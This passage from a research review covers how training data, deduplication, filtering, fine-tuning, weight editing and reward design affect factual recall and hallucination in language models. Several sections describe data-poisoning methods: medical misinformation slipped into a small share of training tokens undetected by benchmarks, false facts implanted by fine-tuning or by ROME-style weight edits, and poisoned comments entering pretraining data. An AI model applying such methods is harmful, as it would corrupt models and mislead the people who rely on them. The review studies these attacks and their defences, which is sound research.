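To test for cause and effect, the researchers ran a second experiment. They deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, about 30% of C4 in all, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model from scratch on the rest. It did much worse than a model trained on all of C4 on questions that had lost many documents. The two models differed little on questions that had lost only a few, because neither could answer them. The experiment shows that mentions of a fact affect accuracy, but it can't isolate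 the effect of repeated copies, since the deleted documents included different articles as well as duplicates.

Collecting more web text may not help much with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that the same facts were common or rare in all five datasets they examined. Larger models did better on rare facts, but extending the trend suggested that competitive accuracy would require about a quadrillion parameters, thousands of times more than BLOOM had.

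Frequently mentioned facts can help a model learn rarer ones. Zucchet and colleagues trained models on invented biographies and found that learning stalled for less time when some people appeared much more often than others. During the stall, the models were learning to attend to a person's name when predicting that person's attributes. The stall disappeared when the researchers restarted training with attention patterns copied from a model that had already learned to do this. However, models trained on uneven data then learned the least-mentioned people slowly. Changing the mix during training produced more knowledge than any fixed mix. These results don't support making every fact appear equally often when training time is limited.

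### Verbatim copies and restatements

Repeating a fact in the same words may teach a model only those words. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work in six sentences, each of which could be worded in about 50 ways. The researchers pretrained small models on everyone's biographies, then trained them further on questions and answers about half the people. They tested the models on the same questions about the other half, whom the models had encountered only in the biographies.

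When trained on one fixed biography per person, the models could complete the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A model with 682 million parameters failed in the same way after reading each biography 1,350 times. Accuracy rose to 96.6% with five biographies per person that differed in wording and sentence order. Different wording without reordering gave only 41%.

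Tests of the models' internal activity suggest why. When a model had trained on fixed biographies, a simple classifier reading its activity could identify a person's employer only 2% of the time until the text was about to name the employer. The model seemed to infer the employer from the preceding sentences, having learned that someone born on a certain date who went to a certain university worked at a certain company. A question gives only the person's name, so the model lacks those other details. When a model had trained on varied biographies, the classifier was nearly 100% accurate before the text had given any of the six facts, so the model had linked them to the person's name.

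A model can learn to recall a fact stated only once if its training data restates similar facts in varied ways. The researchers added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and kept a single biography for everyone else. Accuracy on the people with one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their text had not changed. General text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, which suggests that the varied examples have to resemble the rare ones. The finding may explain why real models can answer some questions about facts that rarely appear in their training data.

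Including questions and answers in pretraining also helped. Models trained at the same time on one biography of each person and on questions about half the people correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. So the order of training matters, as well as the variety of the text.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) supports the value of varied training text but shows that it has limits. The paper compared training on one repeated sentence with training on restatements, questions and implications of the same fact. Models trained on the repeated sentence often got close to the right answer but were exactly right less often than models trained on the varied text.

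In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), performance improved for about 20 verbatim repetitions and then fell sharply, whereas paraphrases kept helping until about 40. This pattern appeared only in models with at least 7 billion parameters, and paraphrasing slightly harmed a 1-billion-parameter model. The gap between paraphrases and verbatim repetitions nearly closed when each training step included a larger share of general text, which kept the model from overfitting to the repeated wording. On tests of individual facts, however, paraphrases had an advantage, which the paper attributes to their varied wording.

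### Storage capacity and low-quality text

A model's size limits how many facts it can hold. In a later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this capacity in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. A birth date with 67,200 possible values takes about 16 bits, and all the attributes in one of their biographies together take about 48.

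Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. These figures hardly changed with the models' depth or width, and no model exceeded 2.3 bits. A 100-million-parameter model could hold just under 4 million of the biographies, including the names, at 2 bits per parameter, and just under 2 million at 1 bit.

Training on 1,000 varied versions of a biography gave a slightly higher storage capacity than training on one version 1,000 times, so varied text does not use up the model's capacity faster. It also makes the stored facts usable. Rewriting the biographies with a language model reduced capacity slightly because it added irrelevant details.

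The researchers estimate that 7 billion parameters would be enough to store everything in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts capacity at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, drawing on a newer measurement of about 3.6. It also cites an estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The two parameter estimates differ by a factor of more than 100 and cover different collections of facts, so it is hard to say how large a model would have to be to hold everything people ask about.

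Low-quality text can use up much of this capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much text about 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once. With 100 presentations of each useful fact, the models stored about 20 times less useful information than they did without this junk. Even with 1,000 presentations, they stored 1.3 times less than models given 100 presentations and no junk.

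Seven times as much text about only 1,000 people did no damage, because the models quickly learned the little information it contained. This fits the FineWeb result, in which full deduplication kept worse text than it removed. But the biographies of the 1,000 people varied in wording, so the experiment does not show that verbatim copies are harmless.

Marking the start of every useful biography with a special token shrank the 20-fold reduction to twofold, and with 300 presentations the reduction disappeared. A developer could similarly put the website's name at the start of each document, and the model would learn which sites' content to store.

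### Repeating part of the data on purpose

Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns directly tested whether repetition reduces false statements. Their paper, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, starts from the theorem that a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the singleton rate. They varied the singleton rate by copying each fact a random number of times and drawing a training set of fixed size. The number of copies came from a Pareto distribution, which gives most facts few copies and some facts very many. By adjusting the distribution's shape, they produced training sets that ranged from mostly repeated facts to almost all singletons.

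The first experiments used very simple models trained on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. The models generated each item from only the one before it, so after "drama" they might produce the year of any drama. The share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50% as the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%.

They then kept the singleton rate fixed and gave extra weight to 312 records, about 6% of the training set, by adding one extra count for each. This halved the share of false records in some cases. Doing the same for every record had no effect, because the proportions returned to their original values. The improvement came from making the model overconfident about a few facts, which is a form of miscalibration.

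The main experiments used 10,000 training biographies and four small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families. Miao and Kearns counted false statements in text the models wrote freely, and separately tested whether the models could complete prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is". In training data with 28% singletons, they repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times in the last third of training. The rate of false statements fell by about 40% in the smallest T5 model.

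Accuracy on the prompts stayed roughly where it was before the repetition began. Without repetition, it would have kept improving slowly. The intervention therefore reduced false statements but also prevented some further learning.

The results for GPT-2 were weaker. Repeating examples late in training increased false statements, and repeating examples early reduced false statements by only 8–10%. Early repetition made no difference to false statements in the T5 models, and repeating examples both early and late helped none of the four models. GPT-2 is closer than T5 in design to today's chatbots, which also predict text from left to right, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to what developers could expect.

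Miao and Kearns argue that these results cast doubt on the assumption that deduplication always helps. However, they never compared a deduplicated web dataset with the original. They also chose which examples to repeat, whereas the most repeated text on the web includes advertisements and templates. Their results support repeating selected facts after deduplication more than they support leaving web duplicates in place.

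It is also unclear how much the method would help someone asking questions, as accuracy on the prompted questions did not improve. A model writing freely can avoid errors by returning to the people it knows best, but this does not help a user who asks about someone else. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model might bring up the repeated facts too often. They suggest repeating singletons in particular, but did not test this.

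Copying singletons would not supply any missing facts. If 20 of 100 training statements give birthdays that appear only once, and a developer duplicates each of them, the singleton rate falls to zero, but the model still has no information about anyone else's birthday. The singleton rate indicates how many facts are missing only if the statements are a natural sample, which they no longer are after copying. Deduplication raises the singleton rate without removing any fact that still has a copy in the data.

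The same caution applies to the experiments that varied the singleton rate. The training sets were all the same size, so those with more repetition contained fewer different people. Models trained on those sets were more reliable on the facts they had seen, but they had fewer facts to learn.

### Rewriting sources in many forms

If varied text makes facts usable, developers can generate it. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to propose ways of studying a document, such as putting events on a timeline, linking new facts to known ones or quizzing itself. The model then applied each strategy to the document, and its output became training text. In one version, they also told the model what kind of test to prepare for.

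They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the source documents for two tests. SimpleWikiQA contains the 3,449 SimpleQA questions that have a Wikipedia page as a source, and FinanceBench asks about companies' financial filings. Each rewriting method produced about 4 billion words. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training on the source documents | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench |
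|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Verbatim repetition | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, told the type of test | 66.3% | 25.2% |
| None, but with the document in the prompt | 65.9% | 44.4% |

On SimpleWikiQA, the best version did as well as the untrained model did when given the right document. On FinanceBench, where many questions also require reasoning, it fell far short of that baseline. A larger model given the documents scored 90.6% on SimpleWikiQA, so much of the remaining error on that test was avoidable.

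Active Reading did better than the generated questions and answers, although it covered slightly fewer of the answers. Its text was much less repetitive, so the researchers credit variety, but they did not vary it independently of the other differences between the methods.

These scores come from favourable conditions, because the researchers used the documents that contained the answers. When they added more Wikipedia pages, up to 16 times as many, accuracy fell substantially. They largely recovered it by raising the learning rate, so that each training step changed the weights more, and by mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text. Some of the models that did poorly gave plausible wrong answers. For example, one said that Geoffrey Hinton won a certain award in 2010, but he had won it in another year.

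They then applied the method to all 6 million Wikipedia articles, generating a trillion tokens, or about 167,000 per article. The resulting model, WikiExpert-8B, answered 23.5% of the full SimpleQA test correctly, up from 7.3% for the original model. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters scored 17.1%, so the quadrillion-parameter extrapolation does not hold if developers can change the training text. Scores rose less on easier tests, from 29.0% to 31.2% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 64.3% to 68.5% on TriviaQA.

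WikiExpert still answered fewer than a quarter of SimpleQA's questions correctly. Lin and colleagues report only accuracy, which shows that the model recalled more facts but not whether it abstained when it could not recall one. The model doing the rewriting may also add false details.

### The missing experiment

A developer can deduplicate training data and still include varied restatements of facts, for example by removing thousands of identical copies of an advertisement while keeping, or generating, many different accounts of the same event. Deduplication mainly endangers factual recall when it removes near-duplicates that state different facts, or when it removes so many copies of good pages that rare junk makes up more of what remains.

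None of these studies isolates the effect of deduplication on false closed-book answers. That would require training otherwise identical models on the same data deduplicated to different degrees, then counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately for common and rare facts. Researchers could use *NanoKnow* (2026), which matches test questions to passages in FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset, and uses a family of small models pretrained entirely on that dataset. This lets them look up whether a model had the chance to learn each answer.

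Such a test would still not show what happens in the largest models. The biography experiments used models with less than a billion parameters, and an effect can reverse with size. Paraphrasing slightly harmed a model with 1 billion parameters but helped one with 7 billion. The biography experiments also used unrelated facts. Real facts give clues to one another, and the web already restates the common ones in many ways, so generated restatements may add less for those than they did for invented people.

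## Experiments on removing false content from data and from weights

Repeating a statement in varied forms during training helps a model learn it, even if it is false. Developers can remove false statements before training or try to correct them in the weights afterwards. Experiments leave little doubt that training on false text causes false answers, but very few have measured how much removing the errors in ordinary web text improves a model. Methods for editing single facts in the weights have mostly performed poorly under realistic conditions.

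### Filtering for quality and checking for truth

"Cleaning" can refer to three kinds of work. Before pretraining, developers filter whole documents, by website or by a quality score. They can also look for individual statements that are false or out of date, and delete or rewrite them. For post-training, they choose which example answers to train on.

Developers routinely filter training data for quality, and *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual method. A developer picks a small set of good documents and trains a classifier to distinguish them from ordinary web pages. The classifier then scores every page, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring fraction. A high score means only that a page resembles the chosen set, so the filter may keep a well-edited article promoting a false cancer cure and discard a misspelt forum post that gives a correct answer.

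*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) examined the filter used to select training text for GPT-3, which favoured text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. The paper used the filter to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as highly factual and 7,700 from outlets with low ratings. The scores did not correspond to the outlets' factuality ratings.

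Filters also keep or discard each document as a whole. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, point out that anyone who can add text to someone else's website can exploit this. A false comment under a sound article can enter the training data along with the article. Quality filtering may still improve recall by removing junk text, which uses up a model's storage capacity.

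Checking each statement would address truth directly, but people can't do it by hand for trillions of tokens, and language models do it poorly. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) built 147 test cases from published corrections and asked GPT-5.4 to find the errors. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of real errors it finds with the share of its flags that are correct, was 10.6% for wrong sentences and 16.9% for wrong words. The original writers and editors had missed these errors, so they are probably harder to spot than the average falsehood on the web, and stronger models have come out since. But a filter that performed similarly would miss many errors and delete a lot of true text.

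Some developers may settle for counting errors and preferring documents with fewer. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to count the false claims, reasoning steps and invalid reasoning steps in a sample of documents. It then searched automatically for the best rule for choosing training documents, using different sets of features. Rules based on the three counts scored 0.95021 bits per byte on unseen web text, where lower means better prediction. Random selection scored 0.95181, and rules that used only features that are easy to compute, such as document length, scored about 0.9504.

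The advantage over features that take little compute is tiny, and it can't be attributed to removing falsehoods, because the search used all three counts together. Bits per byte is also the wrong measure for this purpose, because a model that predicts web text better will also predict the web's errors better.

Few experiments have removed or corrected false statements in pretraining data and then measured closed-book accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that added false statements to training data and measured the harm.

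### False text and false answers

Early evidence came from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, such as that cracking your knuckles a lot causes arthritis. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, which makes sense if models pick up misconceptions from their training text and larger models learn that text better. The models tested are now obsolete, and the test could not trace any particular answer to its source.

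Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested whether false training data causes models to write harmful text. They replaced a small part of the Pile, a public training dataset, with medical misinformation and trained models on the result. Clinicians who didn't know which model had written each passage then judged whether it could harm patients.

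In one experiment, models generated 4.8% more harmful content after one million of their 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) were replaced with misinformation about vaccines. The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer relying on those benchmarks would not have noticed the problem.

Alber and colleagues also built a check on the models' output. It compares medical claims with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases, and flags claims that it can't match. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content with an F1 of 85.7%, which implies that about one flag in five was a false alarm. The method works in medicine because experts maintain such databases. It only checks output, so the falsehoods remain in the weights.

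Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used a stricter comparison in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They further trained eight open models on text that included 1,000 false statements about each of several countries, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained control models on the same text with the true capitals. The models trained on the false statements assigned the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 96–100% of direct comparisons.

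General benchmarks again showed almost no effect from the falsehoods. After the false training, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 4.39 percentage points lower than before on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but only 0.31 points lower than its truthfully trained control, a gap small enough to be chance. Nearly all of the decline therefore came from the extra training rather than the falsehoods.

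Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether the models would use the false facts. In each game, the model answered seven yes-or-no questions about a country's capital, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picked one of eight cities based only on those answers. It picked the false capital in only 3–21% of games, which was more often than with the control models in every case but far less often than the direct comparisons would suggest.

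The false training also caused other mistakes. One model's accuracy in the game fell from 88% to 62%, but it chose the false capital only 10 percentage points more often. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the rule can select a third city. Direct questions about a falsehood can therefore overstate its influence and also miss some of the other mistakes it causes.

### Which falsehoods survive

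Training text often contradicts itself, and models handle some contradictions better than others. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. Each model's score was the probability it gave to the correct solution, divided by the total probability it gave to that solution and every error the generator could have produced. A model that copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

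A model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution in 59% of comparisons when the wrong solutions in its training data contained random errors. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, that share fell to 49%, which is no better than chance. The same pattern held in models with up to 3 billion parameters. When a consistent false rule supplied 80% of the solutions, the model preferred the false solution in 90% of comparisons. Models also failed to favor the truth in Wikipedia paragraphs when Krestnikov replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo" in half of the text.

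The one exception was a false rule that spoiled only the first step of each calculation. The correct solution had a small advantage over this rule, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for it. The models were small and most of the experiments used artificial maths, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about commercial systems.

Still, the results suggest that cleaning would do the most good if it removed misconceptions that thousands of pages state in the same way. Scattered errors, such as a mistyped year on one website, do less harm if other pages give the right year. Widespread misconceptions are also harder for an automatic checker to find, because the checker may have learned them from the same pages.

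### What happened when researchers corrected the text

Tian and Rizoiu also ran a small experiment that comes close to testing the effect of cleaning training data. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action of some kind against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained copies of a model on the false posts, on corrected versions of the same posts or on neutral text, and then asked each copy for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

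Models trained on the false posts claimed in 15 of 36 answers that there had been arson arrests. Correcting the posts reduced the count to 3 of 36, and with neutral text it was 1. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight.

A further experiment varied the number and the wording separately. When the training text gave the correct figure of 24 but still used the phrase "arrests for arson", 58% of the models' responses claimed there were arson arrests. When it gave 183 but described charges over deliberately lit fires, no responses made that claim, though 42% repeated the wrong number. A fact-checker who corrected only the number would have left the more damaging claim in place.

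The corrected posts were less successful at teaching the truth. At the end of training, no model in any group gave 24 when asked how many people police had charged. The experiment covered one claim with three training runs per group, so it can't show how often this happens.

### Choosing fine-tuning examples

Even true statements can cause errors if a developer introduces them at the wrong stage. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) studies supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example answers. If the examples contain facts the model did not learn in pretraining, it may learn to state things it has no basis for.

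To find out which facts a version of Google's PaLM 2 already had, the researchers asked it each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For every prompt they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, making 170 answers per question. They called a fact highly known if the most probable answer was right with all ten prompts, and maybe known if it was right with only some. A fact was weakly known if only random samples were right, and unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. Unknown facts made up 36% of their dataset.

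They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different mixtures of known and unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Its accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. As it went on to learn the rest, accuracy on the test questions fell. A simple formula accounted for 86% of the variation:

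accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model had learned to answer, and U is the share made up of unknown facts that it had learned to answer. Learning an unknown fact did about as much harm as learning a known fact did good.

The next table shows the results when each training set contained only one kind of fact. The last column covers test questions that the model answered reliably before fine-tuning.

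| Facts in the fine-tuning set | Accuracy at the best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on highly known facts after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

After long training on unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the highly known facts wrong. The harm also spread between subjects. For example, training on unknown locations led to more errors on questions about company founders. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to give answers that were not based on its existing knowledge.

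The best training set contained "maybe-known" facts, which the model got right only some of the time. After training on it, the model's accuracy on other maybe-known facts was about 70%, compared with 60% after training on highly known facts alone, so these examples seem to have taught it to retrieve such facts more reliably.

Developers can avoid most of the harm by stopping training early. They can also remove the unknown examples, which barely changed accuracy at the best stopping point and prevented most of the later decline. Or they can keep the unknown questions and change their answers to "I don't know". When half the training facts were unknown, this reduced the share of questions the model answered from 100% to 59% and raised accuracy on those it answered from 43% to 62%. As a share of all questions, right answers fell from 43% to 36% and wrong answers from 57% to 22%, so the net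 score (right minus wrong) rose from −14 to 14.

Gekhman and colleagues tested one model on short questions, but they cite several other experiments with similar results, including one that used multiple-choice questions. They add that the developers of Llama 3 matched its fine-tuning examples to facts the model had already learned. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews later work on the cause. One study found that fine-tuning on new facts makes the answers it teaches more probable even in irrelevant contexts. In another, models answered unfamiliar questions the same way that unfamiliar questions were answered in the fine-tuning data, which fits the good results from fine-tuning on "I don't know" as an answer.

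A true statement is therefore not always a good fine-tuning example. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared human-written documents with text generated by the model, using several filters to remove incorrect claims. It found that a model's internal estimate of what is true can be a useful filter. This makes sense if examples work best when they match what the model has already learned.

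Further training can still add facts, as it did in the Active Reading experiments, which rewrote each source in many forms. Gekhman and colleagues gave each new fact as a single question and answer, which is close to the verbatim repetition from which models learned so little in the biography experiments.

### How editing a single fact works

If a model has already learned a falsehood, a developer may want to correct it without retraining. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) introduced ROME, a method that changes one association directly in the weights.

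The researchers first looked for where a model stores a fact. They gave it a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal activity as it produced "Seattle". Then they reran the prompt with random noise added to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so that the model no longer gave the right answer, and restored the original activity in one place at a time. This brought back "Seattle" mostly when they restored components called feed-forward layers in the middle of the model, at the last token of the subject's name.

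ROME treats part of one such layer as a lookup table in the form of a matrix, W. A vector k, which represents the subject, goes in, and a vector v = Wk comes out, carrying information associated with that subject. To change the fact, the method searches for an output v* that makes the model give the new answer. It then replaces W with

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) × (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ ÷ ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

where k* is the vector for the subject and C summarises the inputs that the layer normally receives. If k* goes into the new matrix, v* comes out exactly. The use of C keeps the outputs for typical other inputs as close as possible to what they were. MEMIT, a later method from the same group, makes many such changes at once and spreads them over several layers.

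The method works equally well for inserting falsehoods. Han, Nebelung and colleagues inserted false biomedical facts into a model by changing 1.1% of its weights, without reducing its performance on other biomedical tasks (*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, 2024).

### Realistic tests of editing

A correction should also carry over to related facts. If an edit changes who is prime minister of the United Kingdom, the answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" should change too. *MQuAKE* (Zhong et al., 2023) found that edited models could usually state the new fact but failed badly on such two-step questions. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2024) likewise found that editing methods often left related facts unchanged, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

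Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, showed that editing corrected even the targeted facts much less reliably than earlier tests had suggested. They took 19,249 questions from three standard datasets, including SimpleQA, and used six editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers. Earlier work had reported success rates of about 96%, but when the researchers tested one model, Llama 2, with the usual method for question answering, the average was 38.5%.

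They traced the difference to four features of the older tests:

- The test used the same bare prompt as the edit, with no instructions or other context.
- While the model was answering, the test fed it the correct words so far, so an early mistake could not lead to others.
- The test cut off the output at the length of the correct answer.
- An answer that was partly right received partial credit.

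The second and third features had the largest effects, and both require the tester to know the right answer in advance. One edited model was asked to name the first woman nominated to India's upper house, and the stored answer was Mary Kom. It replied that Mary Kom was the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics. An older test would have stopped after the name and counted the reply as correct. With ROME and Llama 3, letting the model finish its answer reduced the success rate from 78% to 56%. Some answers failed because they were badly written, such as those that repeated the right name over and over, so the realistic scores don't measure false statements alone.

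Real users would also need many corrections. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another and then tested all of them. The table gives their results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. FT-M fine-tunes the model on each new answer, while GRACE and WISE store edits in added components. The last column shows how often unrelated answers stayed the same.

| Method | Older test, one edit | Realistic test, one edit | Realistic test, 1,000 edits | Unrelated answers kept after 1,000 edits |
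|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 56% | 23% | 0.4% |
| ROME | 99% | 69% | 0.1% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 97% | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GRACE | 100% | 2% | 2% | 100% |
| WISE | 91% | 12% | 7% | 10% |

ROME and MEMIT had wrecked the model by this point. Each edit slightly disturbs what the matrix already holds, and the disturbances add up. In a smaller test with MEMIT, Yang and colleagues made 100 edits in five batches and found that later batches quickly undid the earlier ones. With 1,000 edits, MEMIT did best when it made them all in a single batch, but no method scored above 30% at any batch size. GRACE preserved everything else in the model but hardly ever produced the new answer.

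These experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and methods from 2024 or earlier. Newer methods are designed to limit the damage. AlphaEdit, by Fang and colleagues (2025), restricts each weight change to directions that barely affect the layer's output for a large sample of existing knowledge. This protects unrelated facts but does not by itself update related ones.

### Correction by further training

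In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and Dumas (2025) tested how deeply different methods implant a fact. They checked whether the model used the fact in reasoning several steps away from it, whether it kept to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled the activity for facts it had learned normally. Direct edits to the weights did poorly on these tests. Fine-tuning on many generated documents that treated the fact as true often succeeded, except where the new claim contradicted basic knowledge about the world. That exception may matter less for correcting errors than for inserting falsehoods, because a correction usually fits with what the model has learned elsewhere.

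Tian and Rizoiu first trained their misinformed models further on text that did not mention the affected countries, to see whether the false capitals would fade. In one experiment, the number of prompts that drew a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals restored the direct answers, and the models then preferred the right capital in at least 96% of comparisons. But these corrected models scored 10.8% in the guessing game, below the 12.5% expected from chance, while models that had never seen the falsehoods scored 88.4% after the same corrective training.

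That failure comes from an extreme case, in which the original training had swapped the capitals of 11 countries and left out the true ones entirely. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, as they usually do on the web, the corrected models still scored 82.7% in the game. The main result also rests on three runs with one model. In some other models, the corrective training damaged performance in the game even when there had been no falsehoods to correct.

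A developer who corrects a fact should therefore test the original question along with paraphrases, related facts, tasks that depend on the fact, and a sample of unrelated questions. This is practical for a handful of important errors, but a model may have learned many thousands. Correcting the data before the next round of pretraining looks safer for that many, though no one has measured how well it works at scale.

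### Errors that cleaning cannot reach

*HALoGEN* (2025) sorted hallucinations in about 150,000 outputs from 14 models by their likely origin. In some cases, the training data held the right information but the model recalled it wrongly. In others, the data itself was wrong. The rest were fabrications with no apparent source. Cleaning the training data can prevent only the errors that come from wrong data. Their share is hard to estimate because many developers do not release their training data.

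Cleaning the training data can harm a model's knowledge of rare facts. Suppose a page about a small town contains 50 statements, one of them false, and is the only page that names the town's first mayor. A filter that deletes the page also removes the 49 true statements, and the model can no longer learn the mayor's name. Rewriting the false sentence would avoid this loss, but that requires accurate fact-checking, which language models have so far struggled to do. Even if the page is kept, the model may not learn the name from a single mention.

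Cleaning the data also cannot supply a fact that was never in it. The proofs about unseen birthdays show that a calibrated model will state false birthdays even when it is trained on perfectly accurate text. If cleaning deletes a wrong birthday without adding the right one, the model can't repeat that error, but it may still make up a date.

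## Training experiments that penalise false answers

Cleaning the training data does not stop a model from guessing, but post-training can discourage guesses by rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones. In experiments since 2025, this has more than halved the false answers that some small models give to closed-book questions. The models mostly learned to abstain on questions they would have got wrong, rather than answer them correctly.

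### How feedback reaches the weights

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question and a judge scores each one. The judge may be a person, a second model trained to predict people's preferences, or an automatic checker that compares the answer with a stored answer or with documents. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, and the cycle repeats with new answers. Because the procedure trains only on answers the model writes, it includes the right answer only if the model produces it.

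Most of the recent experiments use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others in its group. An answer's advantage is

(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, and two answers are right, four are wrong and two are "I don't know". The table shows the advantages under two kinds of reward.

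| Response | Reward for right answers only | Advantage | Three-valued reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (2) | 1 | +1.73 | +1 | +1.51 |
| Wrong (4) | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| "I don't know" (2) | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |

With the first reward, training discourages "I don't know" exactly as strongly as it discourages wrong answers. The second reward makes "I don't know" more likely, because this model is wrong more often than right. If four answers had been right and two wrong, "I don't know" would have had an advantage of −0.30 under the second reward, and the model would have learned to answer instead.

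An alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on a fixed set of answer pairs to make the better answer in each pair more likely. Both methods usually include a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which limits how much the model can exploit quirks in the scoring.

### Why guessing pays, and how a penalty changes that

If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a model with a 1% chance of being right averages 0.01 points by answering and 0 by abstaining, so it should guess. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Giving −1 to both errors and abstentions doesn't help, because the two still score the same.

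They propose a different rule, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering has a better expected score than abstaining, which always scores zero, only when the model's confidence is above t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds.) For t = 0.9 it is 9 points. The next table gives the average score for answering at several levels of confidence.

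| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% confident should therefore answer if the threshold is 0.75 and abstain if it is 0.9. The clerk who needs each fact to be 99.9% reliable would have to set a penalty of 999 points.

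A developer can get the same threshold by fixing the penalty for errors at 1 point and changing the reward for abstaining to 2t − 1. Abstaining then earns half a point when t is 0.75. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method for training models to abstain that uses this version and lets the user set t for each question.

The derivation shows what a model should do if it can estimate how likely it is to be right, but doesn't measure how accurate real models' estimates are.

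### Early experiments

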